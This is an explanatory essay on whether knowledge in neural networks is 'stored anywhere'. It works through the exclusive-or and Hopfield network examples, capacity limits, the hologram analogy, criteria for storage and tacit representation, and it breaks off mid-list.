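# Whether what a neural network has learned is stored anywhere, and what follows for the distinction between software and hardware

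## The question, and what a trained network consists of

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them over a great many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks with billions of these numbers. Such a model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody entered that fact as a separate item and usually no single number in the model represents it.

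In a remark that people still repeat, the American psychologist David Rumelhart, a leading figure in 1980s neural-network research, said that a network's "information is not stored anywhere in particular. Rather it is stored everywhere." He thought it was better to describe information as "evoked" than as "found". *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) quotes the remark and cites a 1986 chapter that Rumelhart wrote with Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland.

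In Rumelhart's wording, the information is still stored, but it is spread out. Some people go further and argue that if a learned fact has no place of its own, the network does not store it at all. A system that stores nothing it has learned, they add, has no software apart from its hardware, and nobody can explain or control it in the ways that work for programs. Whether this reasoning holds depends first on how such a network works.

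### Units, weights and activations

Duede cites the chapter that lays out the general framework of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), a two-volume work that uses "exclusive or" as one of its small examples. In this example, a network receives two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Five units in three layers are enough: two input units, two hidden units (hidden because they connect only to other units in the network) and one output unit.

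The number a unit holds at a given moment is its activation. The number on a connection is a weight, also called a parameter. Each hidden unit multiplies every activation that reaches it by the weight on its connection and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold of 0.01, the unit's activation becomes 1; otherwise it becomes 0. The output unit then does the same with the hidden units' activations.

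Suppose hidden unit A has a weight of +1 from the first input and −1 from the second, hidden unit B has the reverse, and the output unit has +1 from both. With inputs 1 and 0, the sum at A is 1 and the sum at B is −1, so A's activation is 1 and B's is 0. The sum at the output unit is then 1, so the network outputs 1. With inputs 1 and 1, the weights cancel at both hidden units, so neither sum passes the threshold and the output is 0. The network needs only six weights and three thresholds to produce these outputs. They stay the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input.

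A large network works in the same way with longer lists of numbers. If *a* is the list of activations in one layer and *W* is the table of weights leading to the next, then the next layer's activations are *g*(*Wa*), where *g* is a fixed function applied to each sum. The network repeats this step layer by layer from input to output. In a language model, the input is text turned into numbers, and the output is a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. Current models add operations that let the activations for one word affect those for another, but the two sorts of number involved are still weights and activations. The model computes activations for a particular input and keeps them at most for the length of a conversation.

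Rumelhart and his co-authors wrote that the pattern of connections "constitutes what the system knows", while the pattern of activation captures what the system is representing at a given time. They also wrote that such a system has "no executive or other overseer". Each unit computes its own value from the inputs it receives.

### How training sets the weights

Philosophers and psychologists call work with neural networks connectionism. Its central goal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, is to find the right set of weights for a task. The usual method is gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of error.

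One connection is enough to show the arithmetic. If the incoming activation is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the output is 1. If the wanted output is 3, the error is 2, and the loss, defined here as half the square of the error, is also 2. A small increase in the weight lowers the loss at a rate of 4 per unit of weight, which is the error times the incoming activation. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8, and the loss drops to 0.72. Rumelhart and his co-authors call this the delta rule, because the change in the weight is proportional to the difference between the wanted activation and the actual one.

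Backpropagation calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed, working backwards from the output one layer at a time. This makes it possible to adjust weights deep inside the network, which have no target output of their own. The yes-or-no threshold in the small example would not work with this calculation, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the result exactly the same. Networks trained this way therefore use functions whose output can change gradually. A common one leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero.

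Each training example can change every weight. Duede points out that adding or removing a single example, changing the step size, or repeating the whole training alters the weights, and with them the contribution of each unit throughout the network. Two networks that behave much alike may therefore have quite different weights. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the network.

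### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, which represents something, from its content, which is what it represents. In the exclusive-or network with the inputs 1 and 0, the vehicle is the activation of 1 at hidden unit A, and its content is that the first input is on and the second is off. This case is easy because one unit carries one readable content. The rule the network follows, "exactly one of the two", is a harder case because no single weight carries it. If that rule has a vehicle in the network, it is the six weights and three thresholds together.

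The phrase "learned representation" can therefore refer to a passing pattern of activations or to the lasting weights that produce it. AI researchers mostly use it to mean the activations. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on memory, John Sutton finds the same ambiguity in the older word "trace", which writers on memory use for both the fleeting pattern and the disposition that makes it possible.

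Duede bases an argument on a second ambiguity, in the word "representation". In one sense, a state of a network is a representation if it has identifiable effects on what the network does. Duede regards it as trivial that networks have representations in this sense. In another sense, a representation must correspond to something in the world, as the parts of a scale model correspond to the parts of a bridge. Duede's example is a network that predicts how much energy a material absorbs or releases when it forms. Its builders saw that activations in the first layer grouped the chemical elements by their place in the periodic table, and that later layers responded to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they had assumed from the start that the layers represent such things, and that the activations alone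 do not establish this.

### Where the numbers are

The weights have definite physical locations. A language model with 70 billion weights, each stored as a two-byte number, takes up 140 gigabytes. If the weights are spread evenly over eight processor chips, each chip's memory holds 17.5 gigabytes of them. The computer has an address for every weight. If a table of weights has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and the machine stores it row by row, the weight in row 3, column 5, counting from zero, begins 2 × (3 × 8,192 + 5) = 49,162 bytes after the start of the table. An engineer can read, copy or overwrite the weight stored there.

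*Differential Functionalism* (2026), a speculative paper on consciousness, compares a stored-program computer to Otto, a character in a well-known philosophical thought experiment who writes down in a notebook what he cannot remember. The computer has notebooks for both its memories and its code, and the processor has to consult them. This description of the hardware is ordinary computer engineering, though the paper's conjectures about experience are much more doubtful. The machine keeps data and code in memory, fetches them for use, and divides the work among devices that exchange results from time to time.

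Sutton remarks that the files on a computer are the same in the morning as they were the night before, whereas a brain may reorganise its information overnight. A trained network in a data centre resembles the computer in this respect, because its weights are a file that does not change while nobody is training the network.

So the dispute is about what the numbers represent, not their values or positions, which anyone with access to the machine can list. An engineer who has the whole list may still not know which weights, if any, hold the fact about Paris.

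### Three things one might call the program

A network's "software" may refer to different things, one of which is the code that runs it. Programmers write this code by hand, and without the engineering that makes it fast, it is short. It loads the weights, then repeatedly multiplies and adds, applies the fixed functions and picks the next word. It contains nothing about France. Given different weights of the same shape, the same code produces a model that behaves differently.

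The weights are another candidate. They make the difference between a network that can translate and one that produces gibberish, and some early papers describe them this way. In *Putting Knowledge in its Place*, McClelland (1985) proposed a mechanism for programming networks while they run, by loading connection information from a central store into processing structures that could take on different jobs. The connection information serves as the program would in a conventional machine.

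The remaining component is the activations. When a user types "translate this" and then "summarise this", the same weights and code produce two kinds of behaviour. Inside the network, only the activations differ between the two requests. They change with every word, so they look more like a program's working state than the program itself, but they also determine what the network does next.

### The argument in five steps

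The reasoning that leads from Rumelhart's remark to a conclusion about control can be reconstructed as follows.

1. What a trained network has learned takes the form of distributed representations: many units carry each item, and each unit takes part in carrying many items.
2. What is distributed in this way is not stored anywhere.
3. Software must be something stored, and separable from the machine that runs it.
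4. So a trained network has no software layer.
5. So methods of explanation and control that presuppose a software layer fail when people apply them to trained networks.

The first step is plausible because large networks generally do not use the simplest scheme for representing things. That scheme, as *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) explains, uses one unit for each thing to be represented, so that the structure of the physical network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. Readings differ on how far large networks depart from this. On a moderate reading, each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units together pick out the one item that belongs to all their sets. On the strongest reading that Duede considers, every weight helps to compute every content, only the network as a whole represents anything in particular, and changing any weight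 changes the representation everywhere.

The second step relies on a familiar idea of what storing involves. In a local scheme, according to *A Distributed Extension of the Turing Machine* (2018), a unit of information is kept at a location with an address, which is needed to store, read or modify it. In a distributed scheme, the portions of memory given to different items may overlap in arbitrary ways. If storing something means giving it its own address, then overlapping items are not stored.

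Israel Rosenfield rejects storage for a different reason. He holds that remembering is a new act of construction each time, as Clancey (1991) explains in *Review of Rosenfield's The Invention of Memory*. Nineteenth-century physicians met patients who could say a word but not write it, and inferred that the brain keeps separate records for speech and writing. Rosenfield explained such cases as a failure to coordinate processes, without any records. In Clancey's summary, a word "is not a thing that is put away and retrieved", whether from one place or from a distributed network. This view is much more radical than "stored everywhere", and Rosenfield accused even the school of Rumelhart and McClelland of the same mistakes as the rest of AI research.

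The third step expresses an ordinary picture of computing, in which a program is separate from the machine that runs it. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, begin by asking what makes people smarter than machines, and give "software" as the answer one might expect from classical artificial intelligence. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) follows the mathematician John von Neumann in contrasting digital machines with brains. A digital machine learns when something alters the programs in its memory, or perhaps its circuits, and it learns and computes at different times, whereas a brain integrates processing, learning and memory. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, in *Perspectives in Memory Research*, describe memory and processing as "closely intertwined" in artificial networks too, and a reader who accepts the third step may take that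 as a reason for the fourth.

A programmer who wants to know why an ordinary program did something can look for the responsible lines, change them and run the program again. Duede, drawing on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, holds that deep networks lack two kinds of transparency that this procedure relies on: nobody can identify the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs, or tell whether or how the weights carry out such rules. If there are no such rules, trying to find the responsible part and correct or delete it would be a mistake, however good the tools.

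None of these authors defends the whole five-step argument. Rosenfield writes about the brain, and Duede writes about the use of networks as scientific models. Sejnowski and Rosenberg talk of intertwining, but they also say that a network can store information through changes in its connection strengths. The second and third steps of the argument both use the word "stored", and the fourth step follows only if the word means the same thing in both.

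## Distributed representation, with a small memory worked through

The five-step argument infers "not stored anywhere" from "distributed", so it matters what "distributed" means. Hinton and colleagues call a representation distributed when many units carry each item and each unit helps to carry many items. They call the simpler scheme, with one unit per item, a local representation. The argument's first step includes both conditions for a distributed representation. A firm that keeps fifty copies of every customer's file meets only the first condition, because each copy holds only one customer's information.

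In the chapter's account, mental images and sentence structures, for example, would have separate modules, while two different images would be alternative patterns in the same module. The chapter calls such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A network can therefore be distributed in this sense and still have parts that do different jobs.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder wanted a sharper definition because researchers were using the word for quite different things. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, he argues that the essence of distribution is superposition, meaning that many contents share the same space. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes his 1991 version, in which two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. The resources may be units, with different items represented as patterns of activity over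 the same set, or weights, with "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". Superposition comes in degrees, since two items may share all of their resources or only some.

Van Gelder thought weaker definitions of "distributed" were too broad. If the word only meant "spread over many units", an ordinary mental picture would qualify. LibreTexts objects that even superposition is not unique to neural networks, because in older symbolic models one feature can help to define many concepts. In *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), Andy Clark agrees that breaking concepts into small features is nothing new, but holds that superposition does set these networks apart. If LibreTexts is right, some systems that everyone regards as software would also count as distributed, which is a problem for the five-step argument.

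### Activity and knowledge

Discussions of distributed representation often confuse three things: many units per item, many items per unit, and superposed storage in the weights. Recordings from human brains illustrate the first two. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) discusses an estimate that a familiar object activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. The region has roughly a billion neurons, so that is about two million per object. Each neuron may in turn respond to between 50 and 150 objects. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that even the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

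These findings show which neurons become active, but they do not settle where the brain stores what it knows about Jennifer Aniston. Plaut and McClelland stress the distinction between what a unit responds to and where knowledge about an item is encoded, which in a neural network is in the connections. Their example is an early model of reading with three layers of units, for the strokes of letters, for letters in each position, and for whole words. The input "time" activates four letter units, each of which also becomes active for other words, so activity in the letter layer is distributed relative to words. But the knowledge that "time" is a word lies only in the connections of a single word unit, and without that unit the model could not recognize "time" as a word.

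The same example shows that "local" and "distributed" make sense only relative to a chosen set of entities. The letter layer is distributed relative to words and local relative to letters, because each letter in each position has its own unit. Chris Olah's note *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023) makes a similar point with coloured shapes. A network might represent a green square with one neuron for green and another for square. Or it might give each of sixteen coloured shapes an arbitrary pattern over four neurons. People call both schemes distributed, but individual neurons have a meaning only in the first.

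The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what distributed representations are distributed over. He argued that if they are distributed over neurons, the claim is only about how brains implement a psychological theory, and if over other representations, it is the old idea of building complex concepts from simple ones. Shea replies in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that they can be distributed over units that do not individually represent anything. One network he describes classified colours from twelve light readings. Each reading was an eight-digit binary number spread over eight of the network's 96 input units, so a single unit's 0 or 1 makes sense only as one digit of a number.

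A neural network's knowledge is not necessarily distributed, so how widely it is spread has to be measured for each network. LibreTexts describes an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network on a logic problem and then removed its sixteen hidden units one at a time. Removing a unit caused more severe and specific damage when its role was more local.

In work on language models, "superposition" has a narrower meaning, that a layer's activations represent more features than the layer has neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats this as a subtype of distributed representation. The memory worked through below illustrates superposed storage, which concerns the weights, not the activations.

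### Eight units, two patterns

The physicist John Hopfield described this kind of memory in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). He wanted a system that could retrieve a whole item by using part of it as the address. For instance, given "& Wannier, (1941)", it should return the full reference to a physics paper.

Take eight units, each with an activation of 1 or −1. Every unit connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions, which makes 28 connections. The network is to hold two patterns:

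p1 = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

p2 = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)

The storage rule needs no gradual training. For each pair of units, multiply their two values in p1, do the same for p2, and add the results. A pattern thus contributes +1 to a connection if the two units have equal values in it and −1 if they have opposite values. No unit connects to itself. (Hopfield mainly used activations of 0 and 1, but noted that the version with 1 and −1 stores twice as much at the same accuracy.)

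| Connections | Number | From p1 | From p2 | Weight | Weight without p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 4 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 1 and 2 with 7 and 8; 3 and 4 with 5 and 6 | 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 with 3 and 4; 5 and 6 with 7 and 8 | 8 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 with 5 and 6; 3 and 4 with 7 and 8 | 8 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Both patterns contribute to all 28 connections. The contributions agree in 12 of them, giving a weight of 2 or −2, and cancel to zero in the other 16.

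To recall a pattern, set the units to a cue and let them update one at a time, in any order. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the other units' activations, as in the exclusive-or network, and becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose the cue is p1 with its first unit flipped: (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1). Unit 1 has non-zero weights only to units 2, 7 and 8, so its sum is

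2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6.

Unit 1 therefore becomes 1, and p1 is complete again. Updating another unit first gives the same result, because only unit 1 needs to change. The sums for units 2 to 8 are 2, 6, 6, −6, −6, −2 and −2, which match the signs those units already have. Once unit 1 has changed, every unit's sum is 6 or −6, with the sign that unit has in p1, so the network stays there.

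Hopfield proved that a network with symmetric weights must settle in this way. He defined a quantity called the energy, which is calculated by multiplying each weight by the activations at its two ends, adding up the products, and reversing the sign. In this example, the energy is −12 for the damaged cue and −24 for p1. The energy falls whenever a unit changes, and it cannot fall forever because the network has only finitely many states.

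A worse cue can be ambiguous. If units 3 and 4 of p1 are both wrong, the cue differs from p1 and p2 in two places each. The network then ends in p1 if unit 3 or 4 updates before units 5 and 6, and in p2 otherwise. Hopfield saw the same behaviour in larger simulations, where an ambiguous starting state led by chance to one of the memories it most resembled.

Hinton and colleagues write that patterns which are not active "do not exist anywhere". This is true of the activations, which do not contain p1 while the network is resting in p2. They explain that the network can recreate such a pattern because the connection strengths have changed. They also put the word "stored" in quotation marks when they describe adding an item, and whether such a memory really stores anything depends on what storing requires. But the weights are certainly different from what they would have been without p1.

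The same 28 weights would result from using the same rule to store each of two half-patterns twice, (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) and (0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0), where 0 means that the half-pattern leaves a unit out. The memory is local relative to these half-patterns, though it is superposed throughout relative to p1 and p2. Six connections hold one half-pattern, six others hold the other, and the remaining sixteen hold nothing. Plaut and McClelland's point about activity therefore applies to weights as well. Someone who says that an item has no location in a network has to specify which items they are looking for, because a different choice of items may have locations.

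### Taking one pattern out

Subtracting p1's contributions changes all 28 weights, as the last column of the table shows. The weights of 2 and −2 become 1 and −1, and the sixteen zeros become 1 or −1. These are exactly the weights that p2 would have produced alone.

The network can still recall p2, slightly better than before. When the network is in p2, every unit's sum has the right sign and a size of 7, up from 6. The network can recover p2 even with any three of its units flipped. But it can no longer recall p1. If it starts in p1, every unit's sum has the opposite sign to its activation, so the first unit to update flips. The network then moves to p2 or to the mirror image of p2, in which every value is reversed.

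Removing p1 meant changing every connection, but it left the other item intact. An item with no place of its own can therefore sometimes be removed without destroying the others stored in the same connections.

Removing p1 was easy because a copy of it was available and because the storage rule simply adds each pattern's contribution to the weights. Neither condition holds for every network. The copy was necessary because the weights do not record which part of each number came from which pattern. In gradient descent, the change that a training example makes depends on the weights left by earlier examples, and it affects all later changes. Subtracting that change afterwards does not generally produce the network that would have existed without the example.

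### Interference and capacity

The two patterns above interfere with each other unusually little because they are orthogonal, which means that the eight products of their corresponding values add up to zero. Similar patterns interfere more. Suppose the network holds p1 and p2 and then also stores p3, which is p1 with unit 4 changed to −1. When the network is in p1, unit 4 gets a sum of 6 from the old weights and −7 from p3's contributions. The total is −1, so unit 4 flips and the network changes from p1 to p3. The two similar memories have merged into one, while p2 is still stable. Subtracting p1's contributions now would leave a network that still recalls p3, which matches p1 in seven places out of eight.

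Hopfield found the same thing on a larger scale. He stored eight memories in a network of 100 units and varied how many units two of them differed in. When they differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. At 20 they were usually distinct but slightly displaced, and at 10 they often fused.

Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If gorillas have a similar pattern of activity, the same weight changes will make the network more likely to connect gorillas with onions. This effect is generalisation when similar things behave alike, and interference when the items are unrelated. Making the patterns orthogonal would prevent the interference, but it would also prevent the generalisation.

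Unrelated patterns also interfere once there are enough of them. When a network of *N* units holds one of its patterns, that pattern's contributions push each unit in the right direction with a strength of *N* − 1. Every other pattern adds a push in a random direction, with a typical size of about √*N*. These random pushes partly cancel, so with *m* patterns their total is typically √(*mN*). For 100 units and 10 patterns, the correct push is 99 and the noise is about 30. With 50 patterns the noise rises to about 70, and many units take the wrong value, which adds errors to the sums of other units.

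The ratio of signal to noise is therefore roughly √(*N*/*m*), so the number of patterns can grow in proportion to the number of units. Hopfield estimated from simulations that the practical limit was about 0.15 patterns per unit. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods from the physics of magnets to calculate a limit of about 0.138 per unit for random patterns in a very large network. At that limit, about 1.5% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong. Beyond it, the network no longer has stable states close to the stored patterns.

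For perfect recall, a network must store fewer than *N*/(2 ln *N*) patterns, as Amit and colleagues explain, where ln is the natural logarithm. A network of 1,000 units can hold about 138 random patterns with small errors but only about 72 without any. Later work has barely changed the 0.138 figure. *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory* (2024) gives refined estimates of about 0.1382 patterns per unit and simulation results near 0.14, though an earlier fully rigorous proof guaranteed only 0.113. The 0.138 rule is for large networks and random patterns. It would give a capacity of about one pattern for the eight-unit memory, but that network is small and p1 and p2 were chosen deliberately.

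Overloading such a network makes all its memories irretrievable, not just the newest, unless the network has some way of forgetting old ones. When Hopfield put 500 patterns into 100 units, none of them was stable. The weights still held some information about the patterns, though. He could usually tell a familiar pattern from an unfamiliar one because units changed faster at the start when the pattern was unfamiliar.

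The network can also settle into states that nobody stored. The mirror image of every stable pattern is stable too. In Hopfield's trials with 30 units, five patterns and random starting states, about 85% ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, 5% ended very close to one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Hinton and colleagues conclude that such a memory has no sharp boundary between genuine recall and plausible reconstruction. A stable state may result from storing that pattern or from the combined effect of several others.

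### How far the hologram comparison goes

People often explain distributed memory by comparing it to a hologram. The comparison was already influential when David Willshaw wrote his doctoral thesis, *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971), which describes how to make a hologram. A half-silvered mirror splits a laser beam in two. One beam passes through a transparency, such as a picture of a circle, and then falls on a photographic plate. The other falls on the plate directly. The plate records the interference pattern between them, and every point on it receives light from every point of the transparency. When the direct beam alone shines through the developed plate, the circle appears.

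Much of this resembles the eight-unit memory. No part of the plate corresponds to just one part of the circle. In principle the same plate can record several pictures, each with its own pair of beams, and one beam of each pair then serves as the cue for the other. Willshaw calls a store distributed if a single location can help store more than one message, which is true of both devices. Both also seemed to fit an old and puzzling result from the psychologist Karl Lashley, who taught rats to run mazes and then removed parts of their cortex. The damage to their performance depended on how much tissue he removed, not on where it came from.

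The comparison is weaker for recall. A simple hologram is close to linear, so a mixture of two cues produces a mixture of two pictures. Hopfield contrasted his network with linear memories on this point. Given a cue made of 60% of one input and 40% of another, a linear memory produces a muddled output, whereas his network usually restores the first item. Willshaw had similarly found that the Holophone, a linear memory based on the hologram, gave noisy recall when it stored random signals, and that those of his models that worked well were non-linear. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, had already argued that other devices could improve on the features that made holograms attractive as models of memory.

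The comparison is most misleading about parts and wholes. A piece of a hologram can show the whole picture, only less clearly. Computer scientists use "holographic" in the same sense for certain long lists of numbers. According to *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025), any subset of the numbers represents the same thing as the full list, but less precisely. A Hopfield network tolerates damage as a hologram does, since errors increase only slowly as more connections fail, but it does not keep a faint copy of every item in every part.

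If only units 1, 2, 7 and 8 of the eight-unit memory are kept, with all the connections among them, the fragment settles into (1, 1, −1, −1) or its mirror image. Both p1 and p2 have the values (1, 1, −1, −1) at those units, so the fragment cannot distinguish the two memories or reproduce either. A fragment of a large network storing random patterns would usually contain enough units to tell the patterns apart, but it could still restore only the values of the units it had kept. A single connection holds even less information, because its weight reflects only how often two units had the same value across the stored patterns. Every connection in the eight-unit memory bears a trace of every item but none holds a whole item, so Rumelhart's "stored everywhere" is accurate only in the first sense.

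## What it takes for something to be stored

Whether the eight-unit memory stores the pattern p1 depends on what storing requires. Writers on computers, networks and brains have proposed four different requirements, and much of their disagreement comes from treating one of the four as the meaning of "storing".

The weakest requirement is retention, which means that while nobody is using the item, the system remains in a state that retrieving the item depends on. Recovery requires that a suitable request or cue brings the item back. Separate alteration requires that someone can change or remove the item without changing the others. Separate location requires that some part of the system is used only for that item.

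### Four ways to keep something

A filing cabinet with one folder per customer meets all four requirements. Each folder stays in its drawer overnight, and a clerk can find it by the customer's name and rewrite or shred it without changing the others.

Items stored in a compressed archive can overlap. Suppose an archive contains two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the hat". The compression program writes out the first sentence in full. For the second, it writes only an instruction to copy 19 characters from the start of the first, add an "h", then copy the first sentence's last two characters. Most of the "hat" sentence has no place of its own, so wiping the "mat" sentence would destroy both. The program can still change "cat" to "dog" in the "mat" sentence alone by unpacking both sentences, making the change and packing them again. The "hat" sentence then needs a different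 instruction, because the word "cat" can no longer be copied from the "mat" sentence, but the new instruction produces the same sentence as before.

The eight-unit memory resembles the archive. Subtracting p1's contributions changes every weight and removes p1, yet the network still recalls p2.

A formula for the digits of pi is a different sort of case. One such formula adds up the following terms for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

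(1/16^*k*) × (4/(8*k*+1) − 2/(8*k*+4) − 1/(8*k*+5) − 1/(8*k*+6))

The first term of this formula for pi is 3.13333, the first two add up to 3.14142, and the first three to 3.14159. A program based on the formula can calculate a distant digit in base 16 without calculating the ones before it. A user can therefore ask for the millionth digit as if it had an address, but no part of the program holds that digit. No one can adjust the formula so that only that digit changes. A programmer could add a line that prints a 7 at that position, but the program would then store the exception separately.

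| | Retention | Recovery | Separate alteration | Separate location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing cabinet | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Compressed archive | yes | yes | yes, by repacking | only in part |
| Eight-unit memory | yes | yes, from a close enough cue | yes, given a copy of the item | no |
| Formula for pi | yes, as a rule | yes | no | no |

If storing an item only requires keeping it in a form from which it can be recovered, all four systems store their items, including digits of pi that nobody has ever seen. Requiring that each item can be changed separately excludes the formula, and also requiring that each item has its own location leaves only the filing cabinet.

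Only the separate-location test supports the step from "distributed" to "not stored anywhere" in the five-step argument. But the argument also requires software to be stored. If being stored requires a separate location, then a program inside a compressed archive is not software until someone unpacks it, which few people would accept. If "stored" has a weaker meaning that lets the archive store the program, then the network also stores p1.

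The formula for pi also shows why retention and recovery may not be enough for something to count as stored. The formula can replace the digits because they follow a rule. A thousand random digits follow no rule, so keeping them takes about 415 bytes in any encoding. If a network can reproduce a long arbitrary string from a short cue, its weights must carry about as much information as the string, even if nobody can locate that information.

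### Recreating a pattern and reading an address

In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton hold that such networks store only the connection strengths that let them recreate patterns, not the patterns themselves. This is correct about the physical form of what is stored. But a vinyl record contains no sound either, only a groove that makes a record player produce it, and people still say that the song is on the record. They mean the song's content, which the groove preserves in another form.

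*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on AI interpretability (research into how trained models work inside), describes the same ambiguity in the word "feature". Researchers who study image classifiers sometimes use it for a part of the network and sometimes for a property of the picture, such as fur. The essay recommends keeping the two apart. Storage needs a similar distinction, because a network that does not keep a pattern as a pattern may still keep the content.

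The psychologist Charles Gallistel and his co-author Adam King argue that a serious memory must be something a system can write to and later read from, separate from the machinery that does the computing. They don't think connection strengths alone are enough. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, explains their argument with the example of an animal that reaches a lone pine tree. Whether it should turn left depends on whether it saw nearly ripe fruit elsewhere some days ago.

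A system without a separate memory can preserve information about the past only by changing how it will react, so it needs a suitable reaction ready for every sequence of observations that might matter. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten. Gallistel and King call this problem the "infinitude of the possible". A system with read/write memory avoids it by recording "ripe" and looking up the record at the pine tree, and it can use the same procedure whatever the record contains. They add that every useful computing machine built up to 2010 kept memory separate from computation.

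Gallistel and King also have a formal argument from the theory of computation, but Shea thinks it leaves open whether gradient descent builds the equivalent of reading and writing into a network. Shea finds evidence on both sides of the practical argument. Some networks adapt to a new task within a session without any change to their weights, so trained reactions can do more than Gallistel and King supposed. But several game-playing systems improved when engineers gave them a separate store of episodes. Such a system records each situation and the reward that followed. In a new situation, it finds the most similar records and averages their values, counting closer matches more heavily. Each new episode takes up additional space without changing the old ones, but searching takes longer as the store grows.

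This argument strongly supports the claim that read/write memory makes a machine more capable, but it gives less support to the claim that nothing else is memory, since a system can have a memory and be bad at using it. In a sense, someone can also write to the eight-unit network by adding a pattern's contributions to the weights, and read from it by supplying a cue. The network lacks an address that is independent of the item, but that may not matter much, because the brain, as Shea notes, also seems to retrieve episodes by their content, by completing a partial pattern.

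### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three things people mean when they say a system has some piece of information. The information is explicit if the system contains a symbol or other structure that stands for it, and can read that structure. It is implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit. It is tacit if the system is built so that it behaves appropriately without containing any statement of the information.

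If a family database contains the entries "Anna is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Carla's father", the fact that Anna is Carla's grandmother is implicit in it. Nobody can delete this fact without changing one of the two entries. Information can also be tacit. A pocket calculator's circuits carry the one correctly when adding 17 and 25, but they need not contain a sentence stating when to carry.

Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defends the category of tacit representation using the example of the female cricket, which finds a male of her species by his song. Her hearing tube is shaped to transmit the frequency of that song, and each burst of it sets off a short episode of turning and walking. She can therefore reach him without recognising the song, working out where it comes from or planning a route, all of which the task seems to require. Andy Clark concluded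 that the cricket relies on nothing worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer answers that anything that conveys information about the environment to an intelligent system is a representation of some sort, so the cricket has a tacit one.

Clark and Spitzer agree about how the cricket works, so they disagree largely about how widely to apply the word. The drawback of Spitzer's usage is that if the shape of a tube represents a frequency, the retention requirement becomes very easy to satisfy, and a great many bodies and machines store many things.

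Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Dennett's distinction to question a common view of neural networks. Many researchers look for features that a network represents as directions in its activations, meaning weighted combinations of its units. Smith accepts that networks represent many things this way, but doubts that a complete list of such directions would describe everything a network computes, because a network may act on something it never represents as a feature.

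Smith argues that some of a chess program's knowledge must be tacit, however much of the rest is explicit. The program may well have an internal representation of the board, but it still has to work out a legal move from that representation, which is much the same problem as working one out from the real board. Adding an explicit rule about knights would not solve this, because something must apply the rule. At some point the processing must produce the right result without consulting another representation.

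Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its network may explicitly represent that one position is stronger than another. But suppose the program chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A a better expected result. The decision appears somewhere in the system as a value, but the reason for it may appear only in the search as a whole.

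The regress argument shows that some tacit knowledge is unavoidable, but not how much there is. The calculator has little tacit knowledge and relies mostly on its explicit numbers. A language model might be similar or quite different. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and uses AlphaZero only to prove that computing without an explicit feature is possible. If a model does have a goal or a habit in this tacit form, it still passes the tests of retention and recovery, because the weights persist and the behaviour returns in the right circumstances. But searching the model's activations would not reveal a feature that stands for it.

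### A common cause behind a family of answers

Calling knowledge tacit invites an objection that W. V. Quine made to Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar. Many different sets of rules can describe the same behaviour, so if none of them is written down, it is unclear what makes one set the real one. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and dogs floppy ones and the rule that cats have slit pupils and dogs round ones, so one cannot tell from them how the network works.

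Martin Davies answered the objection in 1990 by looking at causes inside the system. Budding adapts the account to language models, using a network that completes sentences about landmarks in Paris and Berlin. Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge:

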